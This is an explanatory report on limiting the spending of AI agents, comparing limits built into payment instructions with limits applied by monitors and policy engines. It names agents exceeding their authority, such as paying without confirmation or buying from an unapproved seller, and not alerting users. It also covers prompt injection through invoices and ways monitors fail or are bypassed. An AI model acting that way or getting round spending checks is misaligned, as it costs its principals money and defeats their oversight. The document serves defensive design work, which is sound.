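# Limiting AI agents that handle money: limits built into the payment instruction compared with limits applied by a monitor

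## How an agent comes to move money, and where a limit can be placed

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks through other software. It searches the web, fills in forms, runs code and, in a growing number of products, pays for things. An agent has delegated financial authority when its principal (the person or organisation whose money it is) lets it move or commit that money without approving each payment.

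*SoK*, a survey of the security of autonomous financial agents (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), defines such an agent by four conditions. The software keeps assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions independently, needs no human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as payment networks, exchanges and other agents. The definition excludes trading tools that wait for a person's confirmation, bots that follow fixed rules, and chatbots that only give advice. The survey also grades autonomy. At Level 0, the agent recommends and people act. At Level 1, it executes pre-approved types of transaction and people approve the exceptions. At Level 2, it executes a broad range of transactions within a policy, and people review periodically. At Level 3, people set only goals and constraints. A company that has an agent pay its suppliers and reviews the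 results at the end of each month is at Level 2.

Payment companies already sell tools that agents can use to pay. Ramp's *Virtual cards for AI agents* (2026), a vendor's guide, describes a virtual card for an agent as a card number with its own spending limit, merchant restrictions and expiry date, which a company can revoke without affecting its other cards. Agents can also pay for a single web request through x402, a protocol that Coinbase initiated. The server responds to the agent's request with a price and payment details, and the agent pays and repeats the request. Thoughtworks' *Why agentic payments require an executable model of organizational authority* reports that the Linux Foundation recently launched an x402 Foundation with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google.

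A principal who wants to limit an agent's authority to move money can make the limit a condition of the payment, so that a payment outside it cannot settle. Alternatively, a separate monitor can inspect the payments the agent proposes and block, delay or escalate them. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post by Denton on the Bank of England's staff blog, lists value caps on agents' wallets and the flagging of unusual payments as separate policy tools. However, a cap can be either built into the payment or applied by a monitor, and how it fails depends on which is used.

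### One payment, from request to record

At a company whose agent pays supplier invoices, a finance manager might ask the agent, in ordinary language, to pay what is due this week. The agent reads the inbox and the supplier files and makes a plan by deciding which invoices are genuine, which are due and which account to use. From the plan it produces a proposed payment with a payee, an amount, a currency and a reference. A check compares the proposal with any rules the company has set. The proposal is then signed with a cryptographic key, a card credential or a bank login, which turns it into a payment instruction. The money moves when a bank, card network or blockchain executes that instruction, a step called settlement. A record is kept for the accounts and for any dispute.

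The later stages of a payment differ between cards and x402. The right-hand column below shows the stages of a payment made through the agent service of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. It is based on descriptions by AWS and LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents.

| Stage | Virtual card | x402 payment through AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed payment | The agent requests a card for the purchase and presents it at checkout | A paid web service answers the agent's request with a price |
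| Check | The issuer compares the charge with the card's limits on amount, merchant type, frequency and region | Software compares the price with the session's budget |
| Signature | The card credentials do the work of a signature | A wallet provider signs, and the agent repeats its request with proof |
| Settlement | The network posts the charge to the company's funding account | Digital currency moves on a blockchain |
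| Record | The charge arrives with data for reconciliation | The session shows the amount spent and the amount left |

When an agent pays by card, it presents its credentials before the main check, which happens while the merchant waits. In the x402 flow, the check comes before the signature, so a payment over budget is never signed. The timing matters most where settlement is final. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts an ordinary web request, where an error usually does little harm, with a blockchain transaction that nobody can reverse and that anyone holding the private key can authorise.

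Human finance departments put checks at the same point. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) cites a survey in which 57% of chief financial officers said they require two approvals or a confirming call for outgoing payments.

### Why a limit in the prompt binds nothing

The finance manager's request is part of the agent's prompt, the text the language model works from. The payment instruction is separate from the prompt, and the model's output connects the two. Mao and colleagues point out that an agent can reason correctly about a trade and still produce the wrong transaction, because of an encoding error, a unit conversion mistake or tampering with the steps in between.

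Including "never pay more than $2,000" in the prompt may make the model less likely to propose a larger payment. But the bank or blockchain that settles the payment never receives the prompt. It checks the signature, the balance and any rules of its own, and a $20,000 payment that passes those checks goes through.

*Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for limiting the resources that agents consume, makes the same distinction. It classes a budget stated in the prompt as soft enforcement, which depends on the agent's cooperation, and an external halt as hard enforcement, which does not. But the framework measures consumption after each action, so one large call can exceed the budget before the halt stops any further calls. That may be tolerable for computing costs, but a single transfer can be the whole loss, so a useful check on payments has to come before the signature.

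*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) reports an experiment on coding agents that separated the effect of a spending cap from the effect of telling the agent about it. Under an enforced cap, a sentence stating the budget had no more effect than a sentence with no content. The empty sentence raised the share of problems solved by 7.2 percentage points compared with adding nothing, which the study attributes to sensitivity to any change in the prompt. Without a cap, the budget sentence was associated with modestly lower spending. The budget was measured in tokens, the units of text a model processes, so the result applies to money only by analogy. It is consistent with the view that stating a limit can influence an agent's spending but does not ensure that the agent stays within the limit.

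### The test for built-in and monitored limits

Vendors describe very different mechanisms as spending limits. In this report, a limit is built in if the payment would not settle when the checking component is absent or bypassed, and monitored if the payment would still settle in either case.

A monitor's limit can fail because the monitor is down or because a payment bypasses it, and the two cases need separate answers. A company can prevent the first by setting the monitor to fail closed, that is, to refuse payments whenever the checking component is down. This does not stop a payment that reaches settlement by another route.

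The test applies to each limit, not to the product as a whole. Under the heading of agent wallets, Alchemy offers one set of permissions that its own verification layer enforces and another that belongs to a key registered on the blockchain. Built-in limits can also draw on a mandate, a signed record of what the principal authorised. The simplest monitors are policy engines, which apply fixed rules. Three borderline cases show how the test works.

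**A card issuer's spending control.** When a charge arrives, Stripe, which issues cards for businesses, checks the balance, the card's status and the customer's spending controls, according to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*. It can then ask the customer's own server for a decision. If the server does not answer within two seconds, a preset default applies. An agent that holds only the card number cannot avoid these checks, but Stripe can time out. For some card programmes, the card network then approves or declines the charge using a fallback configuration. The network may approve a charge that Stripe declined, and the merchant may still collect the money. In Visa's version, called stand-in processing, Visa applies predefined rules on behalf of an issuer it cannot reach. By the test, the spending control is therefore a monitored limit, unless the fallback declines every charge the control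 would decline.

Spending can also exceed the card's limit even when every component is working. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* warns that running totals can lag behind spending by up to 30 seconds and that tips and fees posted later can push the total past the limit. A monthly limit applies to what Stripe approves, and the amount that finally settles can be higher.

**A smart-contract wallet** is an account whose rules are code on a blockchain. MetaMask's *Allowance exceeded* documents a system in which the owner gives another party, such as an agent, a delegation with a spending limit. Code on the blockchain adds up what has already been spent through the delegation and cancels any transfer that would exceed the limit. This check runs as part of settlement, so it doesn't depend on a separate server that could be unavailable. The limit is built in because nobody can spend through the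 delegation without running the code.

Starknet Agentic's *Agent Account* describes a wallet with rolling 24-hour caps on each temporary key. The owner can revoke all these keys at once and can also replace the contract's code after a delay. The caps are therefore built in only with respect to the authority delegated to the agent. They hold against an attacker with the agent's key, but an attacker with the owner's authority could schedule new code without them.

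**A service that checks a budget and then signs.** AWS's *Create a payment session* shows how a developer can open a payment session with an expiry, such as 60 minutes, and an optional budget, such as $100. The service denies further payment requests once the session reaches either limit. If the service is down, no payment is signed and no money moves, as with a built-in limit. But the budget doesn't pass the bypass half of the test. AWS checks the budget, while another company, Coinbase or Privy, provides the wallet that signs, according to NCFA, a Canadian fintech association. Someone who obtained the credentials for the wallet provider could ask it directly to sign a larger payment, and the blockchain would accept that payment because it doesn't check the session budget. The budget is therefore a monitored limit, even though the signature requirement is built in.

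Vendors can make that bypass harder. Coinbase lets customers attach rules to the signing step, and Coinbase's *Policy Engine* lists destination, value and network among the things a rule can test. MetaMask describes a server wallet in which one sealed computing environment both applies the policy and holds the key, so an attacker has no separate signer to call and would have to break into the environment or extract the key. A monitor still applies these limits, because a payment signed after such an attack would settle, but they are much stronger than a check in the agent's own software.

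### Four sources of loss

Losses can come from honest error, manipulation, the takeover of a component, or an agent pursuing a goal beyond its authority.

Agents can make payment errors even when no one is trying to trick them. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 models a client's budget and 80 payment tasks each, with simulated sellers and small real payments. On tasks that mainly tested calculation and accounting, 48 of 324 runs failed. Agents also misjudge what a job will cost. *BAGEN* (2026) tested five leading models in four environments and found them consistently over-optimistic. They kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed instead of alerting the user.

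Manipulation influences the agent's decisions from outside. Its best-known form is prompt injection, in which text the agent reads changes what it does. The model receives its principal's request and the contents of, say, a supplier's PDF as one stream of text, so a line in the PDF announcing new bank details can act as a command. Mao and colleagues identify three channels specific to finance: news and market data, descriptive fields on a blockchain such as token names, and messages from other agents. The attacker can profit directly from the resulting payment.

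A dishonest seller may not need hidden text. When sellers in the benchmark asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. In one task with a budget of $0.024, Sonnet paid the same seller twice and spent $0.013, while Opus refused, bought the item elsewhere and spent $0.022. Both totals were within the budget, so a cap on total spending set at that amount would not have prevented the double payment. Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway they used to test the models, and they scored only one run per model and task. The payments were also far smaller than a company's invoices.

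In a takeover, the attacker controls part of the system, whether a tool, a stolen key or the monitor. A compromised tool can report false prices or send a different transaction from the one the agent requested. The agent's reasoning may be sound throughout.

An agent can also exceed its authority while competently doing what it interprets as its job. Denton recounts how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a journalist without first asking him to confirm. PYMNTS gives a business example in which a company approves a renewal with a named supplier, but the agent finds a cheaper seller and buys there instead. The purchase is within the card's limit, but the company's approval doesn't cover it.

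### The invoice example

Later sections return to the company that pays suppliers, using the same illustrative numbers throughout. Its agent pays 200 invoices a month from an account holding $500,000. One in 200 attempted payments is bad, meaning that the company would not have made it if it had known the facts. The company is considering a cap of $2,000 per payment.

At that rate the company should expect one bad attempt a month. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a month with none is (199/200)^200, or about 37%. With no limit, a single bad payment could take all $500,000 in the account. A working cap reduces that maximum to $2,000, but it does not restrict the number of payments, so 250 transfers at the cap would still empty the account. To limit the total, the company would have to set a separate budget.

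The cap also stops every genuine invoice above $2,000, so the company must split those invoices, route them to a person or leave them unpaid. The burden depends on how many of the 200 are that large. The cap allows a forged invoice for $1,900 whether the company builds the cap into the account or has a monitor apply it.

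## Limits carried by the payment instruction

To build its $2,000 cap into a payment, the invoice company needs an instruction that the settling system refuses if the amount is higher. Stock exchanges have long accepted such instructions. An investor who places a limit order to buy 100 shares at no more than $50 each can spend at most $5,000 plus fees, because the exchange either fills the order at $50 or less or leaves it unfilled.

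A token swap on a blockchain can carry a similar condition. The trader sends one digital currency to a smart contract and receives another from a pool that the contract holds. In a common design, a pool holding x of the first currency and y of the second pays out ya/(x + a) for a deposit of a, ignoring fees. Suppose the pool holds 1,000,000 dollar tokens and 900,000 euro tokens, and the company's agent swaps 10,000 dollar tokens to pay a German supplier. The agent would receive 8,911 euro tokens. If someone else swaps 50,000 dollar tokens just before the agent's swap executes, the agent gets only 8,086.

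This is an example of state drift, a change in prices, contracts or balances between the check of a payment and its execution. The agent's instruction can guard against it by including a minimum output. If the minimum is 8,822, about 1% below the quote, and the output would be lower, the contract undoes the whole transaction. The agent keeps its dollar tokens but still pays the network's fee for the failed attempt. The minimum is a post-condition, a condition on the transaction's result. Here the agent's software chooses it, though other systems derive post-conditions automatically.

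The minimum caps the loss but does not prevent it. Pending transactions are public, and Algithami describes traders who profit by placing their own trades around someone else's. These traders could push the price until the agent receives just over 8,822. If the agent's software sets the minimum to zero, the contract accepts any price.

### One stablecoin transfer, field by field

*ERC-3009*, also numbered EIP-3009, is an Ethereum standard that lets a token holder authorise a single transfer by signing a message, which another party can then submit to the blockchain. x402 payments in USDC commonly use it. USDC is Circle's stablecoin, a digital currency whose issuer aims to keep its value fixed, usually at one dollar. The standard defines six signed fields. The right-hand column shows how the company might fill them in for an invoice of $1,850.

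| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| from | The payer's account | The company's account |
| to | The recipient's account | The supplier's account |
| value | The exact amount | 1,850,000,000 |
| validAfter | The time after which the transfer can execute | Monday, 09:00 |
| validBefore | The time before which it must execute | Monday, 10:00 |
| nonce | A number that works only once | A random 32-byte value |

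The amount looks large because USDC has six decimal places, so 1,000,000 units make one dollar.

Once the company's wallet has signed the message, the supplier or a payment service can submit it. The token's contract checks that the signature belongs to the payer, that the current time falls within the validity period and that the payer has not used the number before. If so, the contract moves the money and records the number as used. Changing the amount or the recipient invalidates the signature. The signature also covers the intended blockchain, and Circle warns that it fails if the signer enters the wrong chain identifier. The standard's reference code checks the validity period against the block's timestamp, as a participant in the discussion thread for *ERC-3009* points out, so the expiry depends on the blockchain's clock and not the company's.

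Eco, a vendor of stablecoin services, contrasts this with ERC-2612, under which the holder signs an allowance that lets a named spender draw up to a set total at any time and choose the recipient. The EIP-3009 standard criticises the common practice of granting "infinite" allowances. If an agent granted one to a trading service, a flaw in that service's contract could later cost the company everything in the account.

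An EIP-3009 authorisation fixes the payment's terms for everyone who handles the message after it is signed, but it does not limit what the signer can authorise. An agent that holds the account's unrestricted key can sign a valid authorisation for $20,000 to anyone. Unit errors also go through, because the contract executes the transfer exactly as signed. One cent is 10,000 units of USDC, so an agent that enters 1,000,000 for a one-cent purchase pays a dollar.

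### The acceptance rule

The settling system's decision has the same form in all these designs:

accept = valid signature AND permitted payee AND amount within the cap AND not expired AND not yet used

EIP-3009 permits payment of an exact amount to a single account. Other instruments allow a list of payees and any amount up to a cap.

Because the conditions are joined by AND, one failure stops the payment, and adding a condition can only reduce the set of payments that pass. The conditions also cannot offset one another, so a $2,050 invoice that exceeds the cap fails even if the company has used the supplier for ten years. To pay it, the company would have to issue a separate instruction or key with a higher cap for that supplier.

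The settling system must be able to check every condition using only the instruction and its own records. Checking the cap requires only the amount, checking the expiry requires a clock, and checking single use requires a list of numbers already used. The instruction cannot include a condition that the invoice is genuine, because neither a bank nor a blockchain has the facts to test it.

A small difference in what a condition refers to can greatly change which payments it allows. A forged invoice with a familiar supplier name and new bank details may pass if the company's list of permitted payees contains names, but it fails if the list contains account numbers.

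The company can also choose how to generate the single-use number. Eco notes that EIP-3009 numbers are random, so a holder can have many authorisations outstanding at once. However, the contract checks only that the number is new. The company could therefore calculate it from the supplier's account and the invoice number, so that a second payment of the same invoice would repeat the number and fail. Software outside the agent's control would have to do the calculation, because an agent that chose its own numbers could pick a new one for the second payment.

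Even so, the rule judges each payment separately, and limiting the total requires a running total as well.

### Card credentials and restricted keys

Card issuers can provide card numbers that work for only one purchase or at only one merchant. Each charge identifies the merchant and the amount, so the issuer can tell whether to accept it. A thief who copies a single-use number after the purchase cannot charge it again.

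Whether the restriction is built in depends on where the check runs. An issuer's own spending control has the weakness described for Stripe, which is that the card network may approve a charge under fallback rules. The restriction is stronger if the card number is a substitute that the network must translate into the real account number, because the network can enforce the restriction during translation and a merchant that holds only the substitute has no other way to charge the account.

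A card charge contains little about what the cardholder wanted. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, merchants, issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has released a draft framework that would let them register and retrieve that information.

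American Express has published its own design, described in ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). The customer first approves instructions, such as which merchant to use and the maximum budget. American Express then generates an identifier and a proof token, and the agent uses the token to obtain a payment credential that replaces the card number. The identifier and token stay with the purchase so the parties can compare it with what the customer approved. The company said the framework had no live integrations yet.

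On a blockchain, smart-contract wallets such as those of Starknet Agentic and MetaMask can limit an agent through a restricted key or a delegation. Algithami points to standards such as ERC-4337, which separate the right to authorise transactions from ownership of the account's key. To set up a restricted key, the owner registers a second key for the agent, together with its limits, and the account's code checks each transaction signed with that key against those limits. Unlike an EIP-3009 authorisation, a restricted key lets the owner set the limits once and the agent fill in the details of each payment.

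To limit a USDC payment, the account's code has to check the recipient and amount in the data passed to the USDC contract. The transaction's direct destination is the contract itself, so a rule that allows any transaction to that contract lets the agent pay anyone. A cap on the transaction's value field does not limit the USDC sent either, because that field records only the blockchain's native currency and is zero for a USDC transfer.

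### Authority as a narrow token

These instruments follow an idea from computer security. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code, on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write to the system directory where it recorded usage statistics, and that directory also held the billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to alter that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

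Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a thing and carries the right to use it. To have the compiler write to a file, the user would have had to give it a capability for that file, and the user had none for the billing file. An agent with a company's full bank login has the same problem as the compiler. If a supplier's PDF names an account, the agent can use the company's authority to pay it. If the agent holds only tokens for approved suppliers, it has no authority to pay a new account named in the PDF. It can still make the wrong payment with a token it legitimately holds.

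Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, showed how a holder can narrow such a token before passing it on. The issuer starts with a secret key K and computes a tag with HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a code that nobody can feasibly reverse:

tag₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

tag₁ = HMAC(tag₀, "amount at most $2,000")

tag₂ = HMAC(tag₁, "expires Monday 10:00")

Each new condition's tag is computed using the previous tag as the key, and the holder passes on only the conditions and the latest tag. The recipient can add a condition by computing one more tag, but removing one would require an earlier tag, which cannot be computed from the latest. The issuer, which knows K, recomputes the chain of tags and checks every condition. For example, a finance system could give the agent a token capped at $2,000, and the agent could restrict it to one supplier before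 passing it to a second agent.

A narrower token can let a principal delegate more tasks. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that the economic value of such infrastructure comes from letting a principal safely delegate more actions, not from maximising the agent's autonomy.

### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, applies this idea to purchases through signed mandates. Google announced it in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards, calls payments made in the user's absence a key addition in that version. The alliance says that Google has since given it the protocol, and that its payments working group is developing specifications from AP2 and a contribution by Mastercard. AP2's documentation still uses version 0.2, and UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a guide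 for merchants that accept AP2 purchases, also refers to that version.

The protocol has two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how much it may pay and to whom, and goes to the parties that handle the money. Each is open while it contains only the user's constraints, and closed once it refers to one particular purchase. If the user is present, the user approves the closed mandates directly. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out the sequence when the user is absent:

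1. Before leaving, the user reviews open mandates that the shopping agent has drafted. They appear on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen controlled by ordinary code and not by a language model. The user authenticates, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs the mandates. Each one contains the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it.
2. The agent finds the goods and assembles an order. The merchant signs the final checkout, with its items and total.
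3. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate with its own key. Both contain the checkout hash, a short code calculated from the merchant's signed checkout. If the merchant changes the order, the hash changes and the mandates no longer match it. Another hash ties each closed mandate to its open one.
4. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks them and releases a payment credential.
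5. The agent sends that credential and the checkout mandates to the merchant. The merchant checks the order, and its payment processor checks the payment before completing it.

AP2 divides the checks among these parties.

| Party | What it checks when the user is absent |
|---|---|
| Merchant | The checkout hash, the permitted merchants, and the permitted items and quantities |
| Credential provider and, where involved, the card network | The payee, amount range, payment method and date, and any budget or limit on repeat payments |
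| Merchant's payment processor | That the credential and payment mandate belong to this checkout, and that the payment mandate is tied to the right open checkout mandate |

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires these checks to run in deterministic code, even if a language model otherwise operates the party's service. A party that does not recognise a constraint must treat it as failed. The party can then return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase directly.

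In the documentation's sample purchase, the user allows the agent to buy one model of sneaker from one merchant for up to $200, and the mandates expire after an hour. The agent finds the shoes for $199, and the purchase passes. If the price were $201, the credential provider would refuse to release the credential.

The documentation is inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, and the sample mandate gives $200 as 20000. But the example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50, which is not a whole number. A credential provider that read the sample's 20000 as dollars would enforce a cap a hundred times too high.

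The single-use condition is weaker in AP2 than in EIP-3009. AP2 forbids the shopping agent to present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the earlier attempt. The documentation permits credential providers, networks and processors to reject overlapping purchases under the same open mandate, but does not require them to. The obligation therefore falls on the agent's side, although AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker. The documentation suggests placing the agent's key behind ordinary code that checks each closed mandate before signing it. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of AP2 version 0.2, places the duty to reject reused mandates on the parties that verify them, which is safer.

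Whether AP2's limits count as built in depends on the deployment. Aviv and colleagues note that the protocol does not change how card networks and issuers process a charge. A purchase outside the limits cannot settle if the account can be charged only with a credential that the provider ties to the mandate and the processor checks again. But if the merchant also has the customer's card number on file, it can submit a charge without a mandate, and the network may approve it. AP2 also allows one company to perform several or all of the roles, in which case the checks are no longer independent. Evidence from live use is lacking. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment, so they built their own test system. They also attacked AP2 agents in ways that left the mandates valid.

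### The European rule on amount and payee

European law already requires some payments to carry their own limits. Under the second Payment Services Directive, when a customer authenticates a remote electronic payment, the provider must tie the authentication to a specific amount and payee, a requirement known as dynamic linking. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which has applied since September 2019, the payer must see the amount and payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either invalidates the code.

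For a batch of payments, the authentication code covers the total and the named payees. If the invoice company were in the European Union, its finance manager could authenticate the payments for a week's 50 invoices together, and the agent could not then add a payee or raise the total without a new code. Dynamic linking has exemptions, including one for dedicated corporate payment systems that regulators consider equally secure, so it may not apply to a business agent's payments.

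AP2's direct mode fits the rule well, because the user approves the exact amount and payee. The mode for absent users is harder to fit, because the user approves a range of amounts, and possibly several merchants, before the final purchase exists. The provider would probably have to rely on an exemption or treat the payment as merchant-initiated.

The European Commission's 2023 proposal for a replacement, the Payment Services Regulation, retained dynamic linking. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on the regulation in November 2025. The existing requirements apply until the new ones take effect.

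### Who sets the limits, and what they leave out

A settling system enforces whatever limit it receives, even a bad one. In AP2, the shopping agent drafts the constraints and the user approves them. If the agent drafts a maximum of $5,000 for a pair of shoes and the user approves it without reading closely, every party will correctly enforce that limit. Aviv and colleagues require verifiers to enforce the constraints but do not assume that the constraints match what the user wanted. AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign with its own key instead of the user's, after obtaining the user's consent, and the merchant then has to trust that company.

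The instruction also limits only the fields it names. According to AP2's documentation, its constraints strictly bound the worst-case financial result even when an agent chooses badly. That is true of the amount spent, if the cap is right and the parties prevent reuse of the mandate, but not of the value of what the user receives. AP2 matches items by their identifiers, so a merchant that ships a worse product under the same identifier still satisfies the constraint. An EIP-3009 authorisation has no field for goods. If an approved supplier bills the invoice company $1,900 for work worth $900, the payment passes all five conditions. This is an in-policy loss, meaning harm done by payments that each satisfy every stated limit.

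In an example from AP2's documentation, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The quantity and price translate directly into constraints, but "close to the main stage" does not. Someone could define a new constraint type that lists acceptable rows, with a procedure for testing it, but any merchant that did not support the new type would have to refuse the purchase. The merchant can also ask the user to return and confirm. Similarly, American Express's planned protection against agent errors may not cover imprecise instructions such as "best" or "really nice", according to ABC Money.

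A payment can depend on the quality of the work if a third party certifies that quality. Mao and colleagues describe the Agent Commerce Protocol, which holds the buyer's money in escrow until an evaluator agent decides whether the seller's work meets the agreed terms. The release condition is built into the payment instruction, but it relies on the evaluator's judgement, so an attacker who compromises the evaluator can have the money released for worthless work.

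## Rule-based policy layers, budgets and running totals

If the invoice company's only limit is its $2,000 cap, an attacker who wants $40,000 can send twenty forged invoices for $2,000 each, a tactic known as payment splitting. A budget limits the total that all payments may move in a session or period. It requires a record of what the agent has already spent, shared by every component that approves payments.

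Companies often keep a running total of an agent's payments in a policy engine. Because the engine applies fixed rules, the company can predict whether it will approve a payment from the payment itself and the recorded state. A $1,900 payment may pass on Monday and fail on Friday, but only because the running total has changed.

### One request through a policy engine

AWS's service for agents, AgentCore payments, is an example. The sequence below follows AWS's *Process a payment* and HKU SPACE's *Technical deep dive* (2026), which reproduces an AWS article on the service's design.

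1. The agent sends the seller's payment request to the service, along with the identifiers of its wallet and its payment session. The service authenticates the caller. The agent never holds the wallet's raw credentials.
2. The service reads the session's expiry time and the amount still available in its budget.
3. It refuses the payment if the session has expired or the price exceeds the amount available.
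4. Otherwise, it reserves the sum by deducting it from the available amount.
5. The wallet provider signs the payment, and the service returns the signed proof to the agent. If signing fails, the service restores the reserved sum.
6. The service logs the amount spent and the amount left.

In the article's example, a financial analyst's agent has a session budget of $10. It buys market data for $0.50, a supply-chain report for $1.20 and a benchmark dataset for $0.80, which leaves $7.50.

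The engine also has to recognise repeated requests. If the connection drops after the wallet provider signs, the agent may not know whether it has paid and may try again. According to AWS's *ProcessPayment*, the caller can attach a unique token, and the service treats repeats with the same token as one request. The token is optional, and AWS's sample code generates a new random one every time it runs, so a program that retried by running that code again would request a second payment.

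### Two payments at the same moment

Suppose the invoice company's agent has $2,500 of its budget left and submits two $2,000 invoices at once. Two copies of the policy engine each check one invoice, read $2,500 as the amount available and approve the payment. The company spends $4,000, which is $1,500 more than it had left. If each copy then subtracts $2,000 from the $2,500 it read and saves the result, the record will also wrongly show $500 still available. Ten simultaneous $2,000 payments could total $20,000 in the same way.

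The remedy is to combine the comparison and the deduction in a single step that no other request can interrupt:

if available ≥ amount, then available := available − amount; otherwise refuse

Computer scientists call such a step atomic. Whichever $2,000 payment arrives first reduces the available amount to $500, and the other fails. AWS's article describes simultaneous spending as normal under heavy use. For instance, an agent booking a trip may pay for flights, a hotel and a car at the same time from one budget.

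Reserving money can lead the service to refuse a legitimate payment. If the wallet provider fails to sign the payment that the $2,000 was reserved for, the service restores the money, but it may already have refused the other invoice. Unless the agent submits that invoice again, a genuine supplier goes unpaid.

### How four products count spending

The table compares AWS's session budget with three other limits. Circle applies transfer limits to its agent wallets, and MetaMask's *Outflow policy* describes a limit for its server wallet. In the Fireblocks system, described in *Policy rule parameters*, companies keep digital assets in accounts called vaults and set rules for the transactions that Fireblocks signs.

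| Product | What it counts | Period | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Payments within one session | Until the session expires, for example after 60 minutes | Refuses further payments |
| Circle | USDC and EURC, its dollar and euro stablecoins, moved through Circle, with token approvals counted in full | One transaction, a day, a week and a month | Rejects the request |
| MetaMask | The estimated dollar value of transfers, swaps and deposits leaving the wallet | The preceding 24 hours | Asks for two-factor approval |
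| Fireblocks | Transfers that match a rule, added up for each user or account or across several | Up to 360 hours | Blocks the transfer or requires approval, depending on the rule |

A session budget does not by itself limit a day's spending. AWS's agent cannot extend its session, but the developer's software can open new ones, and 30 sessions with budgets of $100 each allow $3,000 of spending. Circle's limits cover longer periods, and if the owner sets none, Circle enforces a default of 100 USDC a month.

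The total for a period can reset at a fixed time or cover a rolling window. Chainlink's *VolumeRatePolicy* describes a smart-contract rule whose counter resets when each new period begins. With a daily limit of $5,000, an agent could spend $5,000 just before the reset and another $5,000 just after it, or $10,000 within minutes. A rolling window prevents this by adding up the payments made in the preceding 24 hours. The wallet vendors MetaMask and Cobo both use rolling windows, and Cobo's range from one hour to 30 days. A rolling window requires the engine to store the time and amount of each recent payment, because each one drops out of the total at a different moment.

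Some transactions are hard to count toward a spending limit. If an agent swaps $10 of USDC for ether and later swaps the ether for another stablecoin, MetaMask counts $20 of outflow, although the wallet still holds about $10. This makes the limit stricter than it looks and could cause false alarms for an agent that trades often.

Running totals can overcount or undercount allowances, which let another party draw money later. Circle counts the full allowance when the agent requests it, so an agent that approves $5,000 for a $50 swap uses $5,000 of its limit. Fordefi's *Rule Conditions and Actions*, older documentation from another wallet vendor, describes a daily limit that counts an unlimited allowance as zero. A company using this kind of limit would need a separate rule against unlimited allowances.

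A dollar limit also depends on a price. If Cobo's price feed is unavailable for a token, the limit fails open: the engine skips it and lets the operation proceed. The owner can avoid this by setting the cap in units of the token, which requires no price.

The total that users can move under a Fireblocks limit depends heavily on how the customer configures the rules. In one of Fireblocks's examples, three users face a limit of $1 million in four hours. Together they can move $3 million if the customer applies the limit to each user, but only $1 million if the customer applies it to their combined transfers. A company with three agents would face the same choice.

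The order of the rules matters too. Fireblocks' policy engine applies the first rule that matches a transaction, according to the company's *Policies are an important security tool*. If a customer puts a rule that allows any transfer under $2,000 above one that limits the 12-hour total, every small transfer matches the upper rule. The engine still counts these transfers but never applies the limit to them. Fireblocks recommends putting rules on totals first, and presents them as the defence against payment splitting.

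Fireblocks tells customers whose agents pay through x402 to set an hourly or daily cap in its rules. But according to its parameters page, time limits work only in rules for transfers. An agent pays through x402 by signing a message that the merchant's payment service later submits for settlement, so the cap may not count these signed messages. Customers should test this before relying on the cap.

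### The reference monitor

An accurate running total limits the agent only if the agent cannot spend money without a check against that total. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, considered how to protect a shared computer from a malicious user who has legitimate access to it. An agent under an attacker's influence poses a similar problem, because it has legitimate access to the company's money. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. The mechanism that makes these checks has to meet three conditions.

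**Every access passes through the monitor.** Anderson criticised a Honeywell operating system that confined users' programs to their own memory but suspended the check when the system itself acted on a user's behalf. Payment limits can have similar gaps. Fireblocks' *About Policies* states that its engine covers all transactions created through its console or programming interface. Circle's limits apply only to requests sent through Circle, so a trading service that already has an allowance can draw on it outside Circle without a check. The invoice company would have to make its policy engine the only way to get a transaction signed, and cancel old allowances before the agent starts work.

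At a minimum, the agent must not be able to change the rules or the running total. AWS keeps the session budget outside the agent's control, and Cobo locks an agent's spending limits once they are active. The company using the agent also has to decide which people and systems may change a limit.

**It is small enough to verify.** People must be able to analyse and test the whole mechanism. The Honeywell system and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which Anderson considered far too many. Comparing an amount with a budget takes a few lines of code, but MetaMask's outflow limit also depends on software that simulates each transaction and estimates its value in dollars. If the estimate is wrong, the engine can apply the rule correctly and still reach the wrong answer, so that software must be verified too. A cap in a token's own units is easier to verify than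 one in dollars.

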